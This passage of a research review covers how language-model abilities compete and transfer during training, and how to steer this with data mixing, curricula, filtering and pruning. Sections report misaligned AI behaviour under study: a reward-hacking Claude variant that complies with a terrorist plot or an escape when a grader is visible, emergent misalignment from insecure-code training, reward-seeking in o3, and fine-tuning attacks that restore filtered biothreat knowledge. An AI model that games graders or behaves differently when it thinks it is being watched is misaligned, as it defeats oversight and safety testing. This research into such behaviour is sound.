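Training on combinations of skills seems to transfer better. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising composed tasks also improved the individual skills. A composed task includes practice at each of its parts, so the parts don't always need separate training. Similarly, the chess models learned board facts by predicting good moves.

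### Three ways to lose an ability

Training a model on one ability can lower its score on another. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Forgetting.** The new data change weights that the old ability relied on, and no old examples remain to correct the damage.
- **Limited capacity.** The network can't hold both abilities at full strength.
- **Changed preference.** The network can still do what it did before, but now tends to do something else.

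All of these explanations predict lower test scores, but further experiments can distinguish between them. The table shows what each one predicts if it is the only cause.

| Experiment | Forgetting | Limited capacity | Changed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the prompt | Old ability stays weak | Old ability stays weak | Old ability returns |
| Retrain briefly on the old ability | It returns, often quickly | It returns at the new ability's expense | It returns quickly |
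| Mix old and new data from the start | Both abilities do well | One still limits the other | Both do well if the data show when to use each |

Brief retraining is better at detecting a capacity limit than at separating forgetting from a changed preference. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so a prompt that restores the ability is strong evidence of a changed preference. If the prompt fails, that is weaker evidence of forgetting, because a different prompt might have worked.

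### Reasoning and following instructions

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) describes a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5 models, including versions specialised in mathematics, on about 18,000 mathematical reasoning examples selected from a collection of 40,000. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both improved reasoning, but neither improved instruction following, and the researchers conclude that this kind of training weakens it. Forgetting is an obvious possible cause, because the training data consisted of mathematics.

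*When Thinking Fails* (2025) suggests that changed behaviour is also part of the explanation. It tested 15 models on instructions such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning AI three times, and found that writing out reasoning before the answer could make a model worse at following them. The weights are the same whether or not the model reasons first, so neither forgetting nor limited capacity can explain this part of the loss. Two of the remedies tested let either the model or a separate classifier decide when to reason. These can help only if the model can still follow the instruction when it answers directly.

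A firm capacity limit looks unlikely in at least some models. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He et al., 2025) used further reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the models' own internal signals, to train instruction following in reasoning models. Instruction following improved significantly, while reasoning performance held steady. This result doesn't show whether instruction following had declined through forgetting or a changed preference, because more training could repair either. Testing mathematics-trained models with their written reasoning switched off would help. If they still followed instructions worse than before the mathematics training, the reasoning text could not be the whole cause.

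### A loss that was hard to reverse

Xing, Tu and colleagues at Texas A&M University found a decline that further training did not easily repair. According to The Good Men Project's *AI Can Get 'Brain Rot' Like Humans Do*, they trained four language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of "junk" and control posts from Twitter. Under one definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets and replies, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and at most 500 of these reactions.

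Models trained on junk data skipped steps in their reasoning or answered without reasoning at all. This looks like a changed preference for short answers, but training on better data did not easily restore performance, possibly because the models had lost some of their ability to reason or because the better data contained too few examples of the missing steps. Giving the models worked examples in the prompt would test whether they could still reason step by step.

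The comparison with control posts helps separate the effect of the junk from the effect of further training in general. But the first definition of junk combines popularity with length, so short text alone might have caused the decline. A second sorting, by writing quality as judged by another language model, makes length less of a problem.

### Cheating only when a grader is present

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026), who deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed reinforcement-learning tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", often cheated on benchmarks. On tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet.

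Telling the model that it would receive a grade and making a grader clearly visible could get it to do these things. The same weights produced both refusal and compliance, so training had changed when the model refused without destroying its ability to refuse. A safety test without a visible grader would have missed this change.

In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class. How far a behaviour spreads may therefore depend on both the behaviour itself and what the training examples imply about the situation.

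### When training several abilities together helps

Joint training can also improve abilities beyond those it directly covers. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported using reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic conversations about subjects including health, science and education. They compared the resulting model with one trained with the same amount of computation, so extra training alone can't explain the difference between the two.

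According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks even though trait examples made up only a small share of the training mixture. Training only on health conversations also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking (earning rewards in unintended ways). Training without any health or science examples still improved results on health benchmarks. The traits therefore seem to share something that helps across subjects. The benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves, however, so the gains don't show that traits and technical skills never compete.

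### Why one habit can drive out another

Gandhi and colleagues found signs of competition among four habits they taught Llama. When they primed the model with all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. When they primed it with only backtracking and one of the weakened habits, that habit persisted. This comes close to the counterfactual test of competition, because removing other habits allowed it to survive. With fewer habits to learn, the model may also have practiced each one more during priming.

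The rewards had not penalised the habits that declined. Redwood Research attributes such changes to selection. If grabbing trash earns a reward, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever circuits make the model grab trash, and the model may then use those circuits more often.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this idea a mathematical form. A trait is any measurable property of the model's answers. Let s be the amount of the trait in one answer, and let ω be the probability of that answer after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of ω, weighted by the old probabilities, is 1. The change in the average level of the trait, T, is then

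$$\Delta T=E[\omega s]-E[s]=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

The covariance is positive when training tends to favour answers that show the trait. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in the case where each answer's trait score stays fixed. If the trait is measured inside the network, an answer's score may change when the weights change, which adds another term.

Suppose half of a model's answers include checking, and 75% of those are right, compared with 25% of the others. A training step makes every right answer 10% more likely and every wrong one 10% less likely. The share of answers that include checking then rises from 50% to 52.5%, even though the reward depends only on correctness. If no answer includes checking, s is zero for every answer and the covariance is zero, so selection alone can't start a missing habit.

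The same reasoning shows how habits can compete. Suppose answers that set subgoals are right 60% of the time. Subgoal setting will spread while the model's average accuracy is 50%, but it will decline if other habits raise the average to 70%, even though answers that use it are still right 60% of the time. This could explain what happened in Llama, but Gandhi and colleagues did not measure the covariances.

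### Testing the selection equation

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simple artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on an answer's quality but not on the trait. The trait became more common when it correlated with high quality and less common when it correlated with poor quality.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right for 10% to 90% of the training questions, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. To measure the suggestions' influence, they asked each of 512 test questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked whether the model's answer changed with the suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion by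 the end of training. The Price equation closely tracked the change in the suggestions' influence in all the training conditions.

The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds exactly for any training method. The agreement in the experiment therefore shows only that a limited sample of answers can estimate the equation's terms well. Calculating ω also requires the model from after the training step, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened. Predicting the next change requires a separate theory of how rewards will alter the probabilities.

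### Does varied training favour general strategies?

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can find out which one is responsible for an unwanted trait. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, which are types of task with their own ways of awarding rewards.

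A calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts with a strength of 100, and a general strategy that works in all of them starts at 1. A strategy's strength doubles with every 100 updates in an environment where it works. After 1,000 updates in one environment, both have doubled ten times, and the trick is still 100 times as strong. If the updates are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick doubles once and reaches 200, while the general strategy doubles ten times and reaches 1,024. The shared pathways that learn faster in *The Neural Race Reduction* have the same advantage. The calculation assumes that practice in one environment helps the general strategy equally in every other, which may not be true of a real model.

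One possible general strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader wants and acts accordingly, whatever the task. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, also predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough variety can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare. Geodesic uses another toy model to illustrate why the starting point matters. One example is "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which strategies that are common at the start get more chances to earn rewards and so can become still more common.

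Apollo Research reports tests of Trait Selection Decomposition on several models and reinforcement-learning set-ups, and the results support using it to measure changes in traits. The prediction about variety needs a more specific test that changes only the number of environments and keeps the starting model and the total amount of training fixed.

Few existing experiments on reward-seeking test the effect of greater variety in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run were more likely to choose the behavior they believed the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make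 Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with public checkpoints of Olmo 3 and did not find it. Both studies compare models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, so they can't show what greater variety would do. o3 and Olmo 3 were also trained differently, and either the tasks or the habits they started with could explain the different results.

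## Using these relations to steer training

A developer who knew which abilities depend on one another could order the training data accordingly, withhold data to keep an unwanted ability from forming, or check during training whether abilities are developing as expected. Researchers have used competition between abilities to steer small networks, by briefly suppressing syntactic attention and by choosing data that makes in-context learning last. Using dependency to choose data for language models has proved harder.

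### Choosing data with a graph of skills

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use these relations to steer training. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who suppressed syntax in BERT.) They define a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own data, such that training on some of the data improves the model's score on the rest. An ordered skill set is a collection of skills joined by arrows. An arrow runs from skill i to skill j if the model needs no more data in total to reach a chosen loss on j when trained on an equal mixture of i and j than when trained on j alone.

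The definition excludes two extreme cases. If every skill helps every other, there is no order to exploit, and random sampling works as well as any other method. If no skill helps any other, the best way to teach a skill is to train on that skill.

An arrow from i to j means that examples of i are at least as useful for learning j as the examples of j they replace. This is weaker than a prerequisite, because the model may learn j fully without i, only more slowly. An arrow can also be missing where a prerequisite exists. One of the test tasks, LEGO, gives a scrambled chain of statements such as "r is 1", "y is not r" and "b is not y", and asks for the value of one letter. Working out the fourth letter in the chain requires the third, yet the model learned the fourth better when given added examples about the second letter, and not when given added examples about the third. Perhaps questions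 about the fourth letter already give enough practice at the third, much as predicting good chess moves taught models facts about the board.

To find the arrows, the researchers train one model on each skill alone and one on each pair, then compare the losses. When there are too many skills for this, they train briefly on each skill alone and draw an arrow from it to every other skill whose loss falls. This faster test detects any kind of transfer, even when the model has only become used to the format of the answers.

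### How the data mixture changes

Skill-it, the method itself, divides training into rounds and adjusts the share of data for each skill after every round. It assumes that the loss $L_j$ on skill j shrinks according to

$$L_j(t+1)=L_j(t)\Big(1-\sum_i A_{ij}\,p_i(t)\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the data devoted to skill i and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow from i to j. Under this assumption, a little more data on skill i reduces the loss on skill j in proportion to $A_{ij}L_j$. The method therefore favours skills that influence many others on which the model is still doing badly:

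$$p_i(t+1)\propto\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{\tau=t-w+1}^{t}\sum_j A_{ij}\,L_j(\tau)\Big)$$

The constant η sets how strongly the mixture reacts, and w is the number of recent rounds that count.

Suppose skill 1 helps skill 2 with strength 0.5, each skill helps itself with strength 1, η is 1 and only the latest round counts. If the loss on both skills is 0.7, skill 1 gets 59% of the data and skill 2 gets 41%. If the loss on skill 1 then falls to zero while the loss on skill 2 is still 0.7, the shares reverse. When both losses are zero, each skill gets half.

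The assumed equation allows one skill to help another, but not to be a true prerequisite for it. In the equation, practice on skill 2 always reduces the loss on that skill by the same proportion, even if the model knows nothing of skill 1. If the model could not begin learning skill 2 until it had mastered skill 1, the equation would be wrong at the stage where the order of the data mattered most.

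### Results on arithmetic and language

In three-digit addition, Chen, Roberts and colleagues treated each digit of the answer as a skill. A model with 125 million parameters learned the units digit in 32% fewer steps when half its examples were about the tens digit. Skill-it cut the steps by 59% compared with training on the units digit alone. These results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that learning a higher digit can make a lower one learnable.

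The advantage nearly disappeared when the goal was to learn all three digits. The table compares Skill-it with random sampling from an unbalanced data set and with sampling every relevant skill equally. Natural Instructions is a large collection of language tasks, which the researchers grouped into categories such as summarisation and question answering.

| Test | Random | Equal shares | Skill-it |
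|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO, accuracy | 62.9% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Three-digit addition, loss | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Natural Instructions, loss | 2.173 | 2.115 | 2.103 |
| Natural Instructions, loss on untrained categories | 2.546 | 2.572 | 2.540 |

The paper's main result is a gain of 36.5 percentage points over random sampling on LEGO. Giving each skill an equal share of the training data achieved 35.6 of those points without using the arrows. Still, the arrows did speed up learning. Halfway through training, Skill-it was between 9.9 and 25.9 points ahead of the other methods, and a version of Skill-it without arrows between skills ended with a higher loss.

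The failure of random sampling on LEGO is a sign of dependency. Nearly three quarters of the examples in the unbalanced data were apparently for the last two letters in the chain, but accuracy on these letters stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Extra training on the end of the chain helped little when the model had not learned the beginning.

For the addition task, the differences in the table are smaller than the variation between seeds. On Natural Instructions, Skill-it's loss is 3.2% below that of random sampling but only 0.6% below that of equal shares. The method did better when the goal was a single skill. Training on equal parts of question generation and question answering, in both Spanish and English, gave a 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question generation than the same amount of training on that task alone, even though it made up a quarter of the examples. Skill-it increased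 the improvement to 5.3%.

The largest test continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on RedPajama, a collection of text from seven sources. Average accuracy was 64.4% after 1 billion more tokens with Skill-it's mixture, and 64.3% after 3 billion more tokens drawn equally from all sources. The paper presents this as a threefold reduction in training tokens, but the equal mixture had already reached 64.2% after 1 billion tokens, so neither Skill-it's mixture nor the extra training made much difference. Estimating the arrows also took 1 billion tokens for each source, or 7 billion in all, far more than the method could have saved.

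*Aioli* (2024), which introduced a rival method, compared Skill-it with equal shares on six combinations of data sources. Skill-it lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 0.18 to 0.73 points on five of them and raised it by 0.55 points on the sixth. These effects are small, since perplexity under equal shares ranged from about 17 to 47.

Finding suitable skills may be harder than finding the arrows between them. When Chen, Roberts and colleagues sorted a set of instructions by type, 97.4% of the possible arrows were present. When they sorted legal texts by source, only 3.9% were, and neither graph was much use for steering training. They also tried to recover the five LEGO skills automatically. Grouping examples by the model's internal representations was at most 39% accurate, while grouping them by how their losses changed over ten training runs was 61% accurate.

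### Learning a task with a smaller model

Other tasks in the training data can affect whether a model learns a task at all. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover et al., 2025) trained small transformers on nested maximum, minimum, median and sum operations with the numbers 0 to 25, where sums wrap around after 25. The models wrote out intermediate steps.

Sums alone were the hardest task, requiring at least twice as many parameters as any mixture that included sums, although a mixture contains more to learn. The researchers took a model too small to learn sums alone, trained it on maximum and median, and then, over 1,000 steps, gradually replaced those examples with sums. The model began learning sums immediately. With this method, a model about a seventh of the usual size learned them perfectly.

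Maximum and median are therefore prerequisites for the sum in a small model but not in a large one. They seem to help by teaching the model the order of the numbers. In models trained on mixtures, the number representations were arranged by size and separated odd from even. Models trained only on sums showed no clear arrangement, and Both and colleagues suggest that these models memorised an addition table. After the switch to sums, the small model forgot how to find maxima and medians but kept its ordered number representations.

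A control supports this explanation. The researchers shuffled the addition table so that knowing the order of the numbers no longer helped with sums. Mixing these shuffled sums with maximum and median still made a harder task than any of the ordinary ones except the sum alone. The evidence for two different algorithms is less complete. One of the paper's plots shows a rough separation of odd and even numbers in sum-only models too, and nobody has traced the circuits that do the adding.

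The order of the tasks may matter less here than which tasks the data include. Models that saw sums, maxima and medians together from the start could also be much smaller than models trained on sums alone. This makes the result easier for developers to use, since including a helpful task is simpler than scheduling it.

### Training in stages

Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *CurLL*, tested the effect of training order more directly. They generated 23.4 billion tokens of text in five stages, modelled on what children learn up to about the age of ten. They trained some versions of a 135-million-parameter model on the stages in sequence, up to a given stage, and others on the same data shuffled together. The staged versions generalised better to later stages but did worse on stages they had already trained on.

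A staged version may have generalised better because it had just trained on its most advanced stage so far, which was probably the closest in content to the stages that followed, rather than because early skills prepared it for later ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping that last stage in place and shuffling the ones before it. If the order of the early skills matters, the usual order should still generalise better.

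The pattern of forgetting is more suggestive, because it hints that later training may preserve an early skill by continuing to use it. Kalyan and colleagues had a language model judge which of over 1,300 small skills were prerequisites for which others. The skills that suffered most from staged training, physical development in the first stage and digital literacy in the second, were also among those that later skills rarely built on. But this evidence rests on two broad subject areas and on the model's judgments, some of which the researchers acknowledge are wrong. For example, the model marked a later English skill as a prerequisite for an earlier science skill.

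### Ordering pretraining data

Ordering training text from easy to hard is an old idea in machine learning, but the evidence that it helps large language models is weak. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula based on linguistic difficulty, using Pythia models. All the models went through the same sequence of phases, and the curricula changed only how long each phase lasted and which text the models were trained on during it. Small models trained in random order showed more signs of instability late in training than those trained with a curriculum, but the difference was smaller in larger models. Sorting the text by difficulty also changed when the models saw each source, so the difference can't be attributed to difficulty alone.

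One would expect the same sequence of phases if networks largely create their own curriculum. Shuffled text contains easy and hard material at every step, and the gradient initially favours whatever the network can learn from its current state. Sorting the text would then do little except delay the hard material.

Sorting training data from easy to hard might even do harm, because abilities can compete. Chen and colleagues note that networks already tend to favour simple functions early in training, and their BERT experiments suggest that a simple strategy can hinder another useful one. Easy data could entrench the simple strategy further. For example, a model that first read only sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject could match each verb to the nearest noun without error. It would then have to unlearn this rule to handle "the keys to the cabinet are". In the experiments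 with sums, by contrast, the model learned something from the easy operations that it could use for the hard one. Whether easy data help probably depends on whether the solution they reward forms part of the later one or competes with it.

A curriculum may work better when used only at the start of training. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared five ways of ordering data and six measures of difficulty, and concluded that this kind of warm-up can make training more efficient.

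Saving the best data for the end of training, as developers commonly do, doesn't always work. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that placed the same high-quality data in a different tenth of each training run. The best position was where the finished model had the lowest loss on the training data it had seen at that point. If the learning rate fell in steps, that position could be well before the end.

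The learning rate can even reverse the effect. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the proportion of carefully selected data in the last 10% of training. This produced the best score, 38.10, when the learning rate stayed constant until that final stretch and then fell. When the learning rate had been falling gradually throughout, the same change made the score slightly worse. The report suggests that the learning rate may by then have been too low for the model to adapt, as in the image-recognition experiment where resetting the learning rate nearly removed an apparent critical period. One remedy is to plan the data and the learning rate jointly, as *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) recommends.

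All these studies ordered text by difficulty or quality rather than by measured dependencies between abilities, so their results count against easy-to-hard curricula more than against using dependencies to order training text.

### Withholding data to prevent an ability

If ability B can't form without ability A, a developer could prevent B by removing the data that teach A. This would be useful if B were dangerous and examples of it were hard to recognise, while examples of A were easy to find. The plan also requires that the model can't learn A from the remaining data and that nothing the developer wants depends on A.

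In the largest relevant experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning facts related to biological threats by removing text about the subject itself. They used a public set of questions as a proxy for truly dangerous knowledge. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all of these, 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% in the final phase. In the weaker version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

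The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

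The models may have resisted the attack because it contained too little text to replace what the strict filter had removed. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took about 42 billion tokens out of the main training data, roughly 140 times as many as the attack put back, though many of those documents had little to do with biological threats. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models lacked some foundation that fine-tuning could not quickly supply. To test for such a prerequisite, researchers would have to remove only the background biology, keep the documents about threats, and see whether the model still failed to learn from them.

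The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed what they could recall from memory but not their ability to read and use a text. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of chosen subjects, stopped them from answering this way. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a passage in the prompt.

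Filtering may work less well for tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which removing toxic or harmful text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as complying with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. A model can acquire such a tendency in many ways, so no single body of text is a prerequisite for it. This explanation is still speculation, and the results on facts come from models of one size that score well below the best open models of similar size.

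### Narrow models from broad training

A developer might avoid unwanted abilities by training only on the task that matters, but a narrow skill can require broader training if it depends on other abilities. In the 16-bit parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues, no network learned the composite task unless the data also included its simpler parts. The researchers call their task "fairly contrived", however, and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

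If broad training is necessary, unwanted skills can instead be removed afterwards. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and a composite. They then tried to preserve a network's ability to do one family's composite task while removing its ability to do the other's. They switched off each neuron in turn to measure how much the loss on the wanted task changed, removed the neurons that changed it least, and briefly retrained the network to repair the damage.

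They removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill. In many networks, brief retraining could then partly restore the unwanted skill too. The two skills were unrelated but shared neurons. The overlap varied greatly between seeds, and in some networks the removal worked as intended.

Additional training with a penalty on whole neurons worked better. If $\theta_g$ is the list of weights belonging to neuron g, the loss becomes

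$$L=L_{\text{wanted}}+\lambda\sum_g\lVert\theta_g\rVert$$

Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty tends to push all of a neuron's weights to zero together. After 10,000 training steps on the wanted task alone, the network used far fewer connections. The researchers could then remove more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and retraining no longer brought back the unwanted one.

They also pruned a language model with about 1 billion parameters to specialise it in Python code. After retraining, the pruned model predicted Python better than a small model trained from scratch on the same amount of data. But after enough retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python, so the model evidently had no clearly separate set of Python neurons to preserve. The researchers did not test whether the pruned model had lost its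 other abilities, so the experiment supports using pruning to make small specialised models but does not show that it makes them safe.

### Checking a run against the expected order

A stable order of acquisition could help developers monitor training. Liu and colleagues suggest using their 91 tasks to check whether a model is developing abilities ahead of or behind schedule. If a model had learned to translate but still could not form plurals, the developer might look for a fault in the data. Such a problem might not show up in the overall loss, which is averaged over all the training data. A developer might also treat the appearance of one ability as a warning that a more worrying one is likely to follow.

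The order in which tasks emerge varies too much to support strict rules. Composite tasks emerged before at least one of their parts in 29% of comparisons, so an alarm triggered by this would often go off during normal training. The order also differs between models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81. Assuming a roughly bivariate normal relationship and no ties, about one in five pairs of tasks would emerge in the opposite order in two models, or about 800 of the 4,095 pairs among 91 tasks.

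Even much more reliable rules would cause false alarms when a developer checks many of them. Suppose each of 20 expected orderings holds in 95% of healthy runs, independently of the others. A healthy run then has a 64% chance of breaking at least one. A developer could instead raise the alarm only when several related abilities are late, or when one appears later than in any previous run.

Setting such limits requires several runs with different seeds, which few developers can afford for a large model. Small models are an imperfect substitute, because the order in which their abilities appear can agree less well with a large model's, and the timing varies between seeds. A warning can also come too late if tests are far apart. Liu and colleagues tested checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, so a warning ability and the ability it is supposed to predict could both appear between two tests.

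### The cost of mapping many abilities

Both choosing data and preventing abilities require a map of which abilities affect which others. Testing n abilities by the pairwise method takes one run for each ability and one for each pair:

$$n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Mapping the three digits of a sum takes 6 runs. Mapping the five LEGO skills takes 15, each as long as the final training run that the map was supposed to improve. Mapping 91 tasks takes 4,186 runs. If each of these used only 1% of the final run's computation, the map would take about 42 times as much computation as the final run, and five times that with five seeds. The 1,343 skills in *CurLL* would require over 900,000 runs.

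Estimating the relations with a small model takes less compute. Chen, Roberts and colleagues estimated them with a 125-million-parameter model and used them to choose training data for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, Skill-it still did slightly better on average than equal shares. This works only if the relations stay the same as models grow, and in the experiments with sums they changed.

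Removing abilities one at a time takes less compute than training on every pair. One run without the data for ability A shows how its removal affects all the others, so 91 abilities require 91 such runs and one ordinary run for comparison. But if either of two abilities is enough to support a third, removing one of them will have no visible effect on the third. Finding every case of this kind would take another 4,095 runs, one for each pair of abilities removed together.
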